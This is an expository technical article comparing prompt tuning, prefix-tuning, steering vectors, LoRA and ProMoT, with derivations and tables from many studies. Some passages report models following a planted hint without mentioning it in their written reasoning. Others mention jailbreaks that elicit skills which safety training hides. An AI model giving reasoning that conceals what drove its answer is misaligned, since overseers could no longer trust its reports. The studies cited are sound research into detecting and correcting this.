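Inoculation prompting failed on hate speech because the prompt could not get a safety-trained model to write any. Prompt tuning can fail for the same reason. If no input makes the frozen model behave as the developer wants, training the prompt for longer won't help, and the developer has to change the weights. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Some have proved that a prompt cannot alter certain steps of a model's computation, while others have proved that the right prompt can make a suitable model compute almost anything.

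### What one vector does in one attention head

Consider one attention head working on one position in the text. The head compares its query with each token's key to get a score *s*ⱼ, and uses the scores to average the tokens' values *v*ⱼ:

$$A_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_r e^{s_r},\qquad t=\sum_j A_j v_j$$

Now put one trained vector in front of the text, with score *s*₀ and value *v*₀. The other scores stay the same, but the total they are divided by grows to *Z* + *e*^{s₀}. Let *a* be the share of attention that goes to the trained vector:

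$$a=\frac{e^{s_0}}{Z+e^{s_0}},\qquad t'=(1-a)\,t+a\,v_0$$

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, use this result to argue that a prefix can only push the head's output towards a fixed vector. It cannot change which of the original tokens the head attends to most. An example with three tokens shows why:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
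| *e* raised to the score | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Attention without the vector | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – |
| Attention with the vector | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The trained vector takes half the attention, and the three tokens still share the rest in the ratio 6:3:1.

Training the weights can change that ratio. Suppose the tokens' values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0), so the original output is (6, 3), and fine-tuning reverses the ratio to 1:3:6, which makes the output (1, 3). A trained vector with the value (−4, 3) gives the same output, since half of (6, 3) plus half of (−4, 3) is (1, 3). But the two methods differ on a second input with the same scores and the values of tokens 1 and 3 exchanged. The fine-tuned head gives (6, 3), while the head with the trained vector gives (−1.5, 3). No vector would work for both inputs, because that would require 1 − *a* to equal −1.

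A longer prefix can push the output in more directions, up to one per vector. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the head divided its attention among the prefix vectors in nearly the same way for every input, so most of those directions went unused.

All of this applies to soft prompts too. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that a soft prompt acts exactly like a one-layer prefix at the first layer, and that no prefix is neutral. The second result makes sense because *a* is never exactly zero. LoRA, by contrast, starts from exactly the original model.

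### Why later layers weaken the limit

The first layer's output is the second layer's input, so a push in the first layer can change the scores in the second. Let μ be the trained vector's value in the first layer and αᵢ the attention that position *i* pays to it. If nothing comes between the two attention steps, the second layer's score between positions *i* and *j* is proportional to

$$\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\mu^\top H\mu+\alpha_j(1-\alpha_i)\,t_i^\top H\mu+\alpha_i(1-\alpha_j)\,\mu^\top H t_j+(1-\alpha_i)(1-\alpha_j)\,t_i^\top H t_j$$

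where *H* is a fixed matrix built from the query and key weights. The third term differs from one token *j* to the next, so the trained vector can now change which tokens receive the most attention. But only the last term compares the content of two tokens with each other, and the trained vector can do no more than rescale it. Fine-tuning can change *H* itself.

Real models also have a feed-forward step between attention steps, which transforms each position separately and non-linearly. The combined effect over dozens of layers is too complicated to work out by algebra, so answering the question requires experiments.

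### Tasks a prefix can and cannot teach

Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on number sequences, then tried to teach them new tasks. The first model had one layer and one head, and learned to sort ten digits into ascending order. The others learned four tasks at once: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every number, and adding two. The one-layer version of the four-task model did each task about a quarter of the time when nothing indicated which one was wanted.

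| Original training | New task | Prefix | Weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort | Descending sort | 0% | 85% (full) |
| Four tasks, 1 layer | Any one of the four | 90–98% | Not given |
| Four tasks, 40 layers | Sort up, then add one | 93% | Not given |
| Four tasks, 40 layers | Count repeats | 1% | Not given |
| Four tasks, 4 layers | Count repeats | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |

In the counting task, the model replaces each number with how often it occurs, so 3, 5, 3 becomes 2, 1, 2. None of the four original tasks involves finding equal numbers. A prefix could therefore select a skill or combine two, but it could not supply a missing one. The number of trained parameters doesn't explain the failure, since the prefix and the LoRA correction in the last row had the same number.

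That LoRA run changed only the feed-forward weights and not *H*, so the prefix cannot have failed merely because it could not change *H*. Changing how the model transforms each number was enough to learn the task, and the prefix had too little influence even over that. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy problems and that large models may behave differently.

### Models designed for prompting

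About four months later, the same three researchers published a seemingly opposite result. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove that a single attention head with a long enough prefix can approximate any continuous function on a high-dimensional sphere to any desired precision.

Their prefix is a lookup table. Each vector holds a control point *p*ₖ on the sphere and the wanted answer there, *f*(*p*ₖ), and the head averages the answers by how close the input *x* is to each point:

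$$\frac{\sum_k e^{\lambda\,x\cdot p_k}\,f(p_k)}{\sum_k e^{\lambda\,x\cdot p_k}}$$

With λ = 10, a control point at *x* has 148 times the weight of one 60 degrees away, so the output is close to the nearest stored answer.

This does not contradict the derivation above. The researchers chose the head's weights so that the input tokens get almost no attention, which makes *a* nearly 1, and so that the split of attention within the prefix depends on the input. That split hardly varied in the trained models they had studied earlier. The "pretrained" transformer of the paper's title is constructed by hand, and Petrov and colleagues say ordinary training is unlikely to produce one like it. The construction needs *T* + 2 layers to handle whole sequences of *T* tokens.

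The prefix may also have to be absurdly long. For a sphere of dimension *m* and an error of ε, their bound on the length grows as

$$\varepsilon^{-(10+14m+4m^2)}$$

At *m* = 8, the smallest dimension the theorem covers, the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies the bound on prefix length by 2³⁷⁸, or about 10¹¹⁴. When the weights can be trained, the usual growth is ε⁻ᵐ, a factor of 256. A better proof might lower the prefix bound, and nobody has shown that prefixes need to be this long.

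*Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt, again for a transformer chosen to make this possible. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that a soft prompt can make a single attention layer with random, untrained weights approximate any function that varies smoothly enough. The prompt again works by averaging stored values near the input. This requires some combination of more prompt vectors, larger vectors and a wider network.

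These proofs show that soft prompts are not weak in principle, but they are little help in predicting whether a developer will succeed with an existing model and a hundred vectors. The prompt has to contain the whole function, and training may not find such a prompt.

### How much a prompt can hold

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) uses a counting argument to prove limits for every transformer, not just a constructed one. Nearly identical prompts produce nearly identical outputs, so a prompt of limited length has a limited number of usefully different settings. If there are more possible lists of answers than settings, no prompt of that length can produce most of the lists.

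Let the prompt have *M* vectors and each answer *m* vectors, all of length at most *r*, and let ε be the permitted error. Let *L* be the model's Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can magnify a small change in its input. The number of arbitrary question-and-answer pairs that a prompt can store is then at most about

$$k\approx\frac{M}{m}\cdot\frac{\log(3Lr/\varepsilon)}{\log(r/3\varepsilon)}$$

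For a prompt of 100 vectors, answers of 10 vectors, *r* = 30, ε = 1 and *L* = 1,000, the limit is about 50 pairs. These values are illustrative, but the limit depends only weakly on *L*. For a model a million times more sensitive, it would be about 110. Meyer and colleagues also prove that each model has a ceiling that a longer prompt cannot raise.

A one-layer transformer is even more limited. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that prompt tuning cannot make such a model fit some datasets of only two examples, however many prompt vectors it uses. Meyer and colleagues extend this result to layers with several attention heads, under weaker assumptions.

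Written prompts are weaker than soft prompts in this respect. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a written prompt much shorter than the answers it must produce usually adds little, and that a very long one can make the model give the same answer to every question of the same length. Even deciding whether a good enough written prompt exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

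The limit on stored pairs matters if a prompt has to hold a product catalogue. It matters much less for polite behaviour, because a single rule such as "Do not insult people" applies to every conversation, and a model that has already learned the rule doesn't need the prompt to store the replies.

### A prompt as evidence

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a more practical test of when a prompt is enough. A well-trained model behaves roughly like a Bayesian predictor. It averages the predictions for all the tasks in its training, giving more weight to those that fit the text so far. A prompt adds evidence about which task this is. If the wanted behaviour is one of the training tasks, enough evidence will single it out, but a prompt may not be enough for a new task or a mixture of tasks.

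The researchers tested this by training small networks on flips of many coins, whose chances of heads were spread evenly between 0 and 1. After *h* heads in *n* flips, the best estimate of the chance that the next flip is heads is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One could adapt the network to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time by showing it 100 flips with 20 heads, which gives 21/102, or 0.206. Six flips with one head give 0.25, which is further from the true value. A soft prompt of six trained vectors did better than any sequence of six real flips and made the network's predictions optimal.

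The second target was a mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and the other with an 80% chance. Each sequence came from one of the coins, and the network was not told which. An ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 0.5 at first, 0.68 after one head, and never more than 0.8. The unprompted network gives 0.92 after ten heads in a row. A prompt of ten heads and ten tails would lower that prediction, but one further head after the prompt would then raise the probability only to 0.52, rather than 0.68. Seeing more flips can concentrate the network's estimate of the chance of heads around one value, but it can't concentrate the estimate around both 20% and 80%, as the mixture requires.

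Soft prompts improved the predictions for this mixture without making them optimal, even with 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning succeeded in both kinds of network tested, and LoRA succeeded in the transformer, the only kind where the researchers could use it. The weights clearly had to change in this case, though the transformer had only one layer and the task was very simple. Genewein and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly which tasks a large model's training covered, so it is hard to say in advance which tasks would be new to it.

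A soft prompt could also make an untrained transformer predict coin flips fairly well, which fits the result for random networks. A soft prompt can apparently do more than supply evidence. But the behaviour it produced in the untrained network was fragile, since the predictions quickly got worse beyond 50 flips, the length used in tuning.

### Trained vectors at every layer

The strongest recent evidence against the 2023 limits comes from prefix-tuning. In *ReasonCACHE* (2026), Gupta, Isola and colleagues trained prefixes for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked solutions and tested the model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It scored 41.92%, higher than with LoRA or full fine-tuning on the same data. Ordinary prompt tuning brought only modest gains. Li and Liang had also found in 2021 that training only the input embeddings did much worse than training vectors at every layer.

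Gupta and colleagues also prove that a prefix can do things LoRA cannot. When LoRA adapts the value weights, the change for a token *x* is *BAx*, which always lies in the low-dimensional space spanned by the columns of *B*. A prefix value can point in any direction, and 100 prefix vectors can span 100 dimensions. But LoRA's change depends on the token's content, and a prefix value does not. Neither method can do everything the other can, so this proof is compatible with the earlier one, which compared prefixes with full fine-tuning.

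The experiments are less decisive than the headline score suggests. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions. The LoRA baseline adapted only the key and value weights, whereas the LoRA run that learned to count repeats adapted the feed-forward weights. No method improved on the original score of about 13% on competition mathematics. Weight training lowered it to about 10%, while the prefix did not lower it. The researchers suspect that their training solutions, capped at 4,096 tokens, were too short for such problems.

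An even simpler method can produce some reasoning gains. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze every weight and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Each vector is added to its layer's output at every position, whatever the text. For an 8-billion-weight model, the vectors contain 0.0016% as many numbers as the model has weights. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

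| Model | Untrained | Vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3 | 23.2 | 22.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2 | 36.4 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1 | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |

Only the last model did clearly worse with vectors, recovering about 70% of the gain. The Qwen models could probably already solve many of these problems, and the vectors made them do so more reliably, since a few fixed vectors are unlikely to have taught them mathematics. Part of the gain may also come from formatting. An answer earned a reward only if it appeared in a marked box, and the smallest model's untrained score of 0.3 suggests that it rarely put its answers in one.

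Reinforcement learning favours this outcome because the model learns by comparing its own right and wrong answers, so it learns nothing from problems it never solves. A model trained on another model's solutions can learn from those problems too. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on solutions from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 scored 88.1 on MATH500, one of the six tests, compared with 74.7 for the vectors and 77.3 for full reinforcement learning. The training differed in other ways too, but matching reinforcement learning does not show that the vectors can match the best weight training available.

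The forum post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes a similar experiment with conversation. A base model, trained only to continue text, often answers a question with more questions. The experiment involved training 36 vectors, one per layer, on ordinary chat data while keeping Qwen3-4B-Base frozen. The vectors contained about 92,000 numbers in total, and using three per layer worked better. The steered model followed instructions and called itself an AI assistant. Its main fault was continuing past the end of its reply and writing the user's next message. Even a good run usually broke down after six to eight exchanges.

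The evidence is limited, since it comes from a judge model's scores on 25 short tasks, and those scores did not always match the author's impressions. Still, the result is consistent with the author's interpretation that later training mostly selects patterns already present in the base model.

### Is politeness a new skill?

The experiments are consistent with prompts bringing out abilities a model already has, but not teaching it new ones. Fixed vectors worked well when the frozen model could already do the task some of the time, or could do its parts. They failed at counting repeats and at the two-coin mixture, which needed a computation the model had not learned. The soft prompts distilled from reinforcement-learning experts also worked, which fits this pattern because each expert was trained from the same model that its prompt later steered.

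Avoiding toxic replies mostly requires bringing out an ability the model already has. Even DialoGPT replied inoffensively to more than nine in ten of the Reddit threads in its test. The model also needs to produce such replies after an insult, and the theory doesn't rule out a prompt that achieves this.

To recognise that "exactly right" is a toxic reply, a model has to understand the comment before it. If a small model cannot do that, a prompt probably won't teach it to. Pretraining also matters, since a request to be respectful worked far better on the Olmo model whose training data included 4chan text.

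Because a soft prompt competes with the text for attention, it may also weaken in long conversations. In the three-token example, the trained vector received half the attention because its 10 equalled the text's total of 10. If a long, abusive exchange raised the text's total to 90, the vector's share would fall to 10%. Training can offset this by giving the vector a higher score, but a developer who trains a soft prompt only on short exchanges can't be sure it will work in long ones. A steering vector added at every position and a change to the weights do not weaken in this way.

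A prompt that makes a model polite does not remove its ability to be abusive. Petrov and colleagues argue that if a prompt can only elicit skills a model already has, the success of hostile prompts means that safety training hides unwanted skills without erasing them. A soft prompt leaves those skills in the weights by design, so a user's message can still elicit them.

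## Which approach holds up outside its training data?

A developer who trains a model to stay polite in shopping chats also wants it to stay polite in a political argument. Researchers call this generalisation, but they also use the word for whether a model trained on one task can still do others, such as translation, and for whether a vector built from short questions can control long emails. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. Prompt tuning, for example, can't harm other tasks once the developer removes the prompt, but the prompt may still fail on unfamiliar examples of its own task.

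### Early tests on unfamiliar text

Lester and colleagues compared a soft prompt with full-parameter fine-tuning by training T5 each way on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, then testing it on six other question sets without further training. They scored the answers by F1, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with the correct one.

| Test set | Source of text | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
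|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 | −0.1 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | Biology | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 | 60.7 | +0.9 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 | 67.7 | −1.2 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 | −1.8 |

On the six unfamiliar datasets, prompt tuning averaged 71.7 and full fine-tuning 69.7. Without TextbookQA, prompt tuning falls 0.1 points behind. Lester and colleagues found larger gains where the text differed more from Wikipedia, but the film questions don't fit this pattern.

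They also tested both methods on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. After training on pairs of questions from Quora, a question-and-answer site, the soft prompt reached 76.3% accuracy on pairs of news sentences, compared with 73.1% for full fine-tuning. After training on the news sentences and testing on the Quora questions, the soft prompt's accuracy was 0.5 points higher than full fine-tuning's, but its F1 was 1.2 points lower.

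Li and Liang found larger differences with prefix-tuning. Their models turned tables of facts into sentences. The training data covered nine topics, and the test added five more. The BLEU score measures how many short word sequences the output shares with human-written versions. Adapters are small trained modules inserted between frozen layers.

| Model | Method | Familiar topics | Unseen topics |
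|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Full fine-tuning | 64.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Top two layers only | 53.6 | 18.9 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Adapters, 3% as many numbers as the model | 60.4 | 48.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Adapters, 0.1% | 54.5 | 45.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Prefix-tuning, 0.1% | 62.9 | 45.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | Full fine-tuning | 65.3 | 43.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | Prefix-tuning | 63.4 | 47.7 |

On unseen topics, the prefix beat full fine-tuning by 17.9 points with GPT-2 Medium but by only 4.6 with GPT-2 Large, so much of the 17.9-point gap may reflect how badly full fine-tuning worked on the smaller model. The best published system at the time, a fully fine-tuned T5-Large, scored 52.8 on the same topics, so full fine-tuning of a better-suited model beat every frozen GPT-2.

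On unseen topics, prefix-tuned models tended to leave facts out, while fully fine-tuned models tended to get them wrong. Given a table about a footballer, the prefix-tuned model correctly named the manager of one of his clubs but omitted the other club. The fine-tuned model mentioned both clubs but wrongly said that he managed one of them.

Li and Liang trained models to summarize general news articles and tested them on sport articles. Prefix-tuning scored 31.51 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a human-written text, while full fine-tuning scored 30.26. When the training and test articles covered the same mix of topics, full fine-tuning scored higher, at 37.25 to 36.05.

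### Learning from ten images

More recent evidence comes from vision-language models, which take images as well as text. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted Qwen3-VL-8B to find objects in 20 collections of specialised images, such as aerial photographs and medical scans, with ten labelled images per collection. Results are scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the model draws boxes accurately around the right objects.

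Soft prompts of one to three vectors, placed between the image and the question, averaged 14.2. The best of six LoRA ranks also averaged 14.2, but it trained 174.6 million parameters, while the prompts trained an average of 7,168. The frozen model scored 10.8 without either.

The tie is only approximate, because results varied by 20–28% between random seeds. The researchers also chose the prompt's length separately for each collection but reported one LoRA rank for all of them. LoRA did better on aerial images, scoring 20.2 compared with 9.0 for prompts, while prompts did better on sports, scoring 13.8 compared with 9.6 for LoRA. Neither method learned anything useful from ten medical images, though a specialised detector trained on the same images reached 35.3.

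Because the test images came from the same collections as the training images, this experiment mostly measures how well each method learns from few examples. Li and Liang had found a similar advantage with text, where prefix-tuning beat full fine-tuning by an average of 2.9 BLEU points with 50 to 500 training examples. The lead shrank as the number of examples grew.

Searching over many prompt settings can overfit a set of ten images, even when each run trains only a few thousand numbers. In a second experiment, with Gemma-4-12B, the researchers held back some of the ten images and used them to choose the prompt's settings. On those held-back images, the chosen prompts beat their controls by an average of 11.0 points across eight collections. On the real test, they beat the frozen model by an average of only 0.8 points and did worse than it on three collections.

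### Soft prompts that judge toxicity

In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts of 32 vectors for four frozen models used as judges. They trained the toxicity prompts on 9,615 chatbot replies from online shopping conversations, which people had rated from 1 (very toxic) to 5 (harmless). They then tested these prompts on 940 texts from ToxiGen, which are statements with no conversation around them.

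Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement with human ratings and is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. Three of the four untrained judges had a negative alpha on ToxiGen, and soft prompts improved all four. The best, Qwen 3.5 9B, reached 0.619. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.410, compared with about 0.75 on shopping replies, so a good part of its performance did not carry over.

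Some of what transferred may be only the direction of the scale, which the untrained Llama judge partly read backwards. On the shopping replies, reversing its ratings raised alpha from −0.539 to 0.391, and giving it a longer written guideline raised alpha to 0.644. The ToxiGen test used only the short instructions, so it does not show whether the guideline would have worked there too. Janusko and colleagues did not include a LoRA or adapter baseline, so their study is evidence that soft prompts transfer to some extent, but not that they transfer better than weight training.

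*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for classifiers that flag unsafe requests. On requests like those in the training data, every trained classifier beat a model with 8 billion weights that was given only a written prompt. But they all did worse than the prompted model on jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past safety measures), and they wrongly flagged many more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. These gaps were larger than any difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning. The classifiers had only 400 million weights, so their smaller size may explain much of the result.

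### ProMoT: training the prompt first, then the weights

Tests on new data do not show what training does to a model's other abilities. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) found in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* that full fine-tuning can ruin them within a few hundred steps. They fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual model with 13 billion weights, on RTE, a small dataset where the model must answer "True" or "False" to whether one sentence follows from another.

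After 300 steps, 90% of the model's answers to trivia questions were also "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it gave one of those two answers more than 99% of the time when asked to translate English into German. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model to summarize a story about a motor race, it wrote "True".

Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation, and they showed that it happens early in training. They compared the gradient from the real RTE data with the gradient from a version with shuffled labels, which could teach only the answer format. At the first step the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1, but by step 400 the similarity had fallen to about 0.2. The model learned to write "True" or "False" before it learned which was correct.

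Their method, ProMoT, puts the format into a removable soft prompt before the weights can learn it. In the notation used for the three training problems, it has two stages:

$$P^*=\arg\min_P L(\theta_0,P),\qquad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta,P^*)$$

1. With the weights frozen, train a soft prompt (100 vectors for mT5) for 5,000 steps and keep the best version.
2. Freeze the prompt, leave it attached, and train all the weights for up to 1,000 steps, starting from θ₀.

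The developer then attaches *P*\* for the trained task and removes it for tasks in other formats. This is joint training with a guidance vector fixed beforehand, as in preventative steering. The difference is that this vector supplies a format the developer wants, and the developer can still use it after training.

The researchers tested the model on eight other tasks, with one worked example in each prompt. The table shows the score on the trained task and the average on the other eight. The prompt-tuning figures for other tasks are the original model's, because removing the prompt restores that model.

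| Model and trained task | Trained task: prompt tuning | Trained task: full fine-tuning | Trained task: ProMoT | Other tasks: prompt tuning | Other tasks: full fine-tuning | Other tasks: ProMoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT5, RTE | 91.34 | 92.06 | 92.78 | 17.52 | 15.43 | 20.10 |
| mT5, English to French | 39.28 | 41.80 | 41.30 | 17.52 | 9.15 | 18.87 |
| mT5, multiple-choice science | 73.60 | 77.20 | 81.60 | 17.52 | 0.00 | 17.40 |
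| PaLM 8B, English to French | 13.62 | 33.04 | 32.02 | 26.09 | 17.80 | 22.37 |

ProMoT roughly matched or beat full fine-tuning on the trained task and kept much more of the model's other abilities. The differences on RTE mean little, since successive scores (91.34, 92.06 and 92.78) differ by only two questions out of 277.

Full fine-tuning on RTE did more damage than the average score shows. Scores on six of the eight other tasks fell almost to zero, but the average fell by only 2.1 points because the score on CB, a task very similar to RTE, rose by 27. CB also accounts for about 95% of ProMoT's apparent gain over the original model, and CB's test set has only 56 questions. So after training on RTE, ProMoT mostly preserved old abilities and added few new ones.

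Translation gives better evidence of improvement. After training on English to French, ProMoT raised the BLEU score from 3.97 to 15.52 for English to German and from 1.82 to 18.54 for English to Romanian. Full fine-tuning left both scores below 1, partly because the model kept answering in French. But ProMoT lowered the score for news summaries from 6.41 to 1.49.

With PaLM, prompt tuning preserved performance on other tasks but learned French poorly, scoring 13.62 compared with 33.04 for full fine-tuning. ProMoT came close to full fine-tuning on French and lost 3.7 points on other tasks, while full fine-tuning lost 8.3. These results give a developer who wants one set of weights for many purposes good reason to choose ProMoT, but a developer who can keep a separate copy for French would not need it.

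### Does the order matter?

Wang and colleagues also trained the soft prompt and the weights together in a single stage, the most direct form of joint training. In another run, they trained only the weights and kept a random prompt fixed.

| Training on RTE | RTE | Trivia questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.65 | 17.58 | 6.41 |
| Weights only | 92.06 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Prompt and weights together | 90.97 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
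| Weights, with a fixed random prompt | 92.06 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| ProMoT | 92.78 | 17.64 | 7.02 |

Training both together protected almost nothing, as the toy model of removable guidance would predict.

However, the single-stage run trained both the prompt and the weights at a learning rate of 0.001, which is 200 times lower than the 0.2 used for prompt tuning on its own. The weights had therefore probably learned the format before the prompt changed much. A single-stage run with a higher learning rate for the prompt might do better.

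The first stage also seems to need a soft prompt. When the researchers replaced it with a small LoRA correction before training on French, the trivia score was about 5, compared with 13.63 for ordinary ProMoT. Using a worked example in plain text instead did no better than training the weights alone.

Training on several tasks reduces specialisation by itself, and adding ProMoT reduces it further. When Wang and colleagues used ProMoT to train on RTE and French together, with a separate prompt for each, the average on the other eight tasks rose to 25.88, compared with 20.06 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture.

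*Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a better result for optimising prompts and weights together. Its method, trained on competition mathematics and two sets of reading and reasoning questions, beat a prompt-only and a weights-only method on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. However, school problems are fairly close to competition problems, and this test measures whether a trained skill carries over, not whether the model keeps unrelated abilities.

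### When steering vectors fail to transfer

Steering vectors raise a different problem, because developers often build them from one kind of text and use them on another. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) computed vectors for 36 writing styles from answers to short questions such as "What makes a good cup of coffee?" They then used the vectors to steer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while the models wrote summaries and emails.

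Many vectors worked poorly even on the short questions. Bullet points, capital letters and a formal or informal tone were among the easiest styles to produce in both models, while rhyme and screenplay format were among the hardest. The easy styles affect the whole text and resemble what the models often write anyway. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, but the vector pushes on every token equally.

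The results changed a great deal when the task moved from short answers to summaries and emails. Writing in the second person and organising text under headers transferred badly in both models, while the tweet style became stronger. Performance dropped more on summaries than on emails. The size of these changes is uncertain because one judge model scored the short answers from 0 to 100 and another scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2.

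A steering vector can fail in a new setting because it does not fit that setting or because no vector would work well there. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by building vectors in several settings and testing each vector in every setting. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. Models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and the vectors were meant to make them mention it.

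Steering worked reliably only on Gemma-3 12B, the largest of three models. With the professor hint, it raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but by only 10 and 6 points on two harder tests. Vectors built from one test worked about as well on a second test as vectors built from the second test itself. On Qwen-3.5 9B, steering had an effect on only one test, but vectors built from the other tests also worked on that one. How well steering worked depended much more on the setting in which the researchers used a vector than on the setting it came from.

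Training the vector made little difference. On MMLU, two kinds of computed vector and two kinds of trained vector all raised the share by 24 to 28 points. The vectors also changed what the model reported more than what it did. Gemma chose the hinted answer on MMLU about as often as before, but it failed to mention the hint in 5% of those choices, down from 31%.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for ways to predict whether a steering vector will work. The thesis covers 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat. Each vector is an average of activation differences, and steering was more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions.

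A two-dimensional example shows why. If every difference is (1, 0), the average matches each one exactly. If half are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with each. Steering along this average gives every example some of a change it didn't need. Steering was also more reliable when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the vector. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent some behaviours.

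The model's existing abilities also matter. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) used vectors to make six models perform 12 simple tasks, such as forming plurals. How well a model did a task without steering correlated strongly with how well the vector worked (0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model). This agrees with the evidence that soft prompts mostly bring out abilities a model already has.

These studies did not train any weights for comparison. Behaviour trained into the weights can also depend on context. For example, some cues bring back bad behaviour after inoculation prompting.

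### Fewer trained numbers, or a smaller change?

Lester and Constant attribute the advantage of soft prompts to their small size. Full fine-tuning adjusts billions of numbers and can memorise quirks of the training data, while a prompt with a few thousand numbers has to capture something more general. A rival explanation is that the number of trained values matters little, and freezing the weights helps because it keeps the model close to the original.

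Li and Liang's results on unseen topics count against the first explanation, because training fewer parameters did not always raise scores. Training only the top two layers of GPT-2 changed fewer parameters than full fine-tuning but scored 18.9, compared with 27.7. Adapters with 3% as many parameters as the model also did better than adapters with 0.1%. The methods that did well all left the original weights unchanged, although Li and Liang called the reason for their success an open question.

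Intact weights are not enough to protect a model's other abilities, however. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tested its adapted models on NaturalBench, a set of general questions about images. The LoRA correction that matched the soft prompts at finding objects lowered accuracy from 37.1% to about 24%, and a larger one lowered it to about 16%. The soft prompts caused no loss because the researchers removed them for this test. A small, rank-4 correction hardly changed the results of a different test, in which the model had to locate described objects.

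*The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) found even larger losses with language models. After standard LoRA training, a model with 14 billion weights performed worse on average than one with 1.5 billion. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions greatly reduced the forgetting. With a weak penalty, the model learned the new task slightly better than with ordinary LoRA. Mixing in text similar to the original training data helped further. The penalty does not reduce the number of trained values, so its success supports the rival explanation.

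The size of a change depends on which correct answers a model learns to give. Suppose a question has two correct answers, and the original model gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.1 and wrong answers 0.3. A model that always answers B is perfectly accurate, and so is one that drops the wrong answers but keeps the original 6:1 preference for A. The KL divergence of the new probabilities *q* from the original ones *p*₀ is

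$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

It is log(1/0.1) = 2.30 for the model that always answers B, and log(1/0.7) = 0.36 for the other. Both models are equally accurate, but the first has moved much further from the original.

*RL's Razor* (2025) tested whether this distance predicts forgetting. Models usually forget less with reinforcement learning than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the paper attributes this to smaller changes in their predictions. In a simple image task, the researchers calculated which fully accurate labels were closest to the original model's predictions. A model fine-tuned on those labels forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning, so what the model was trained to predict mattered more than the training algorithm.

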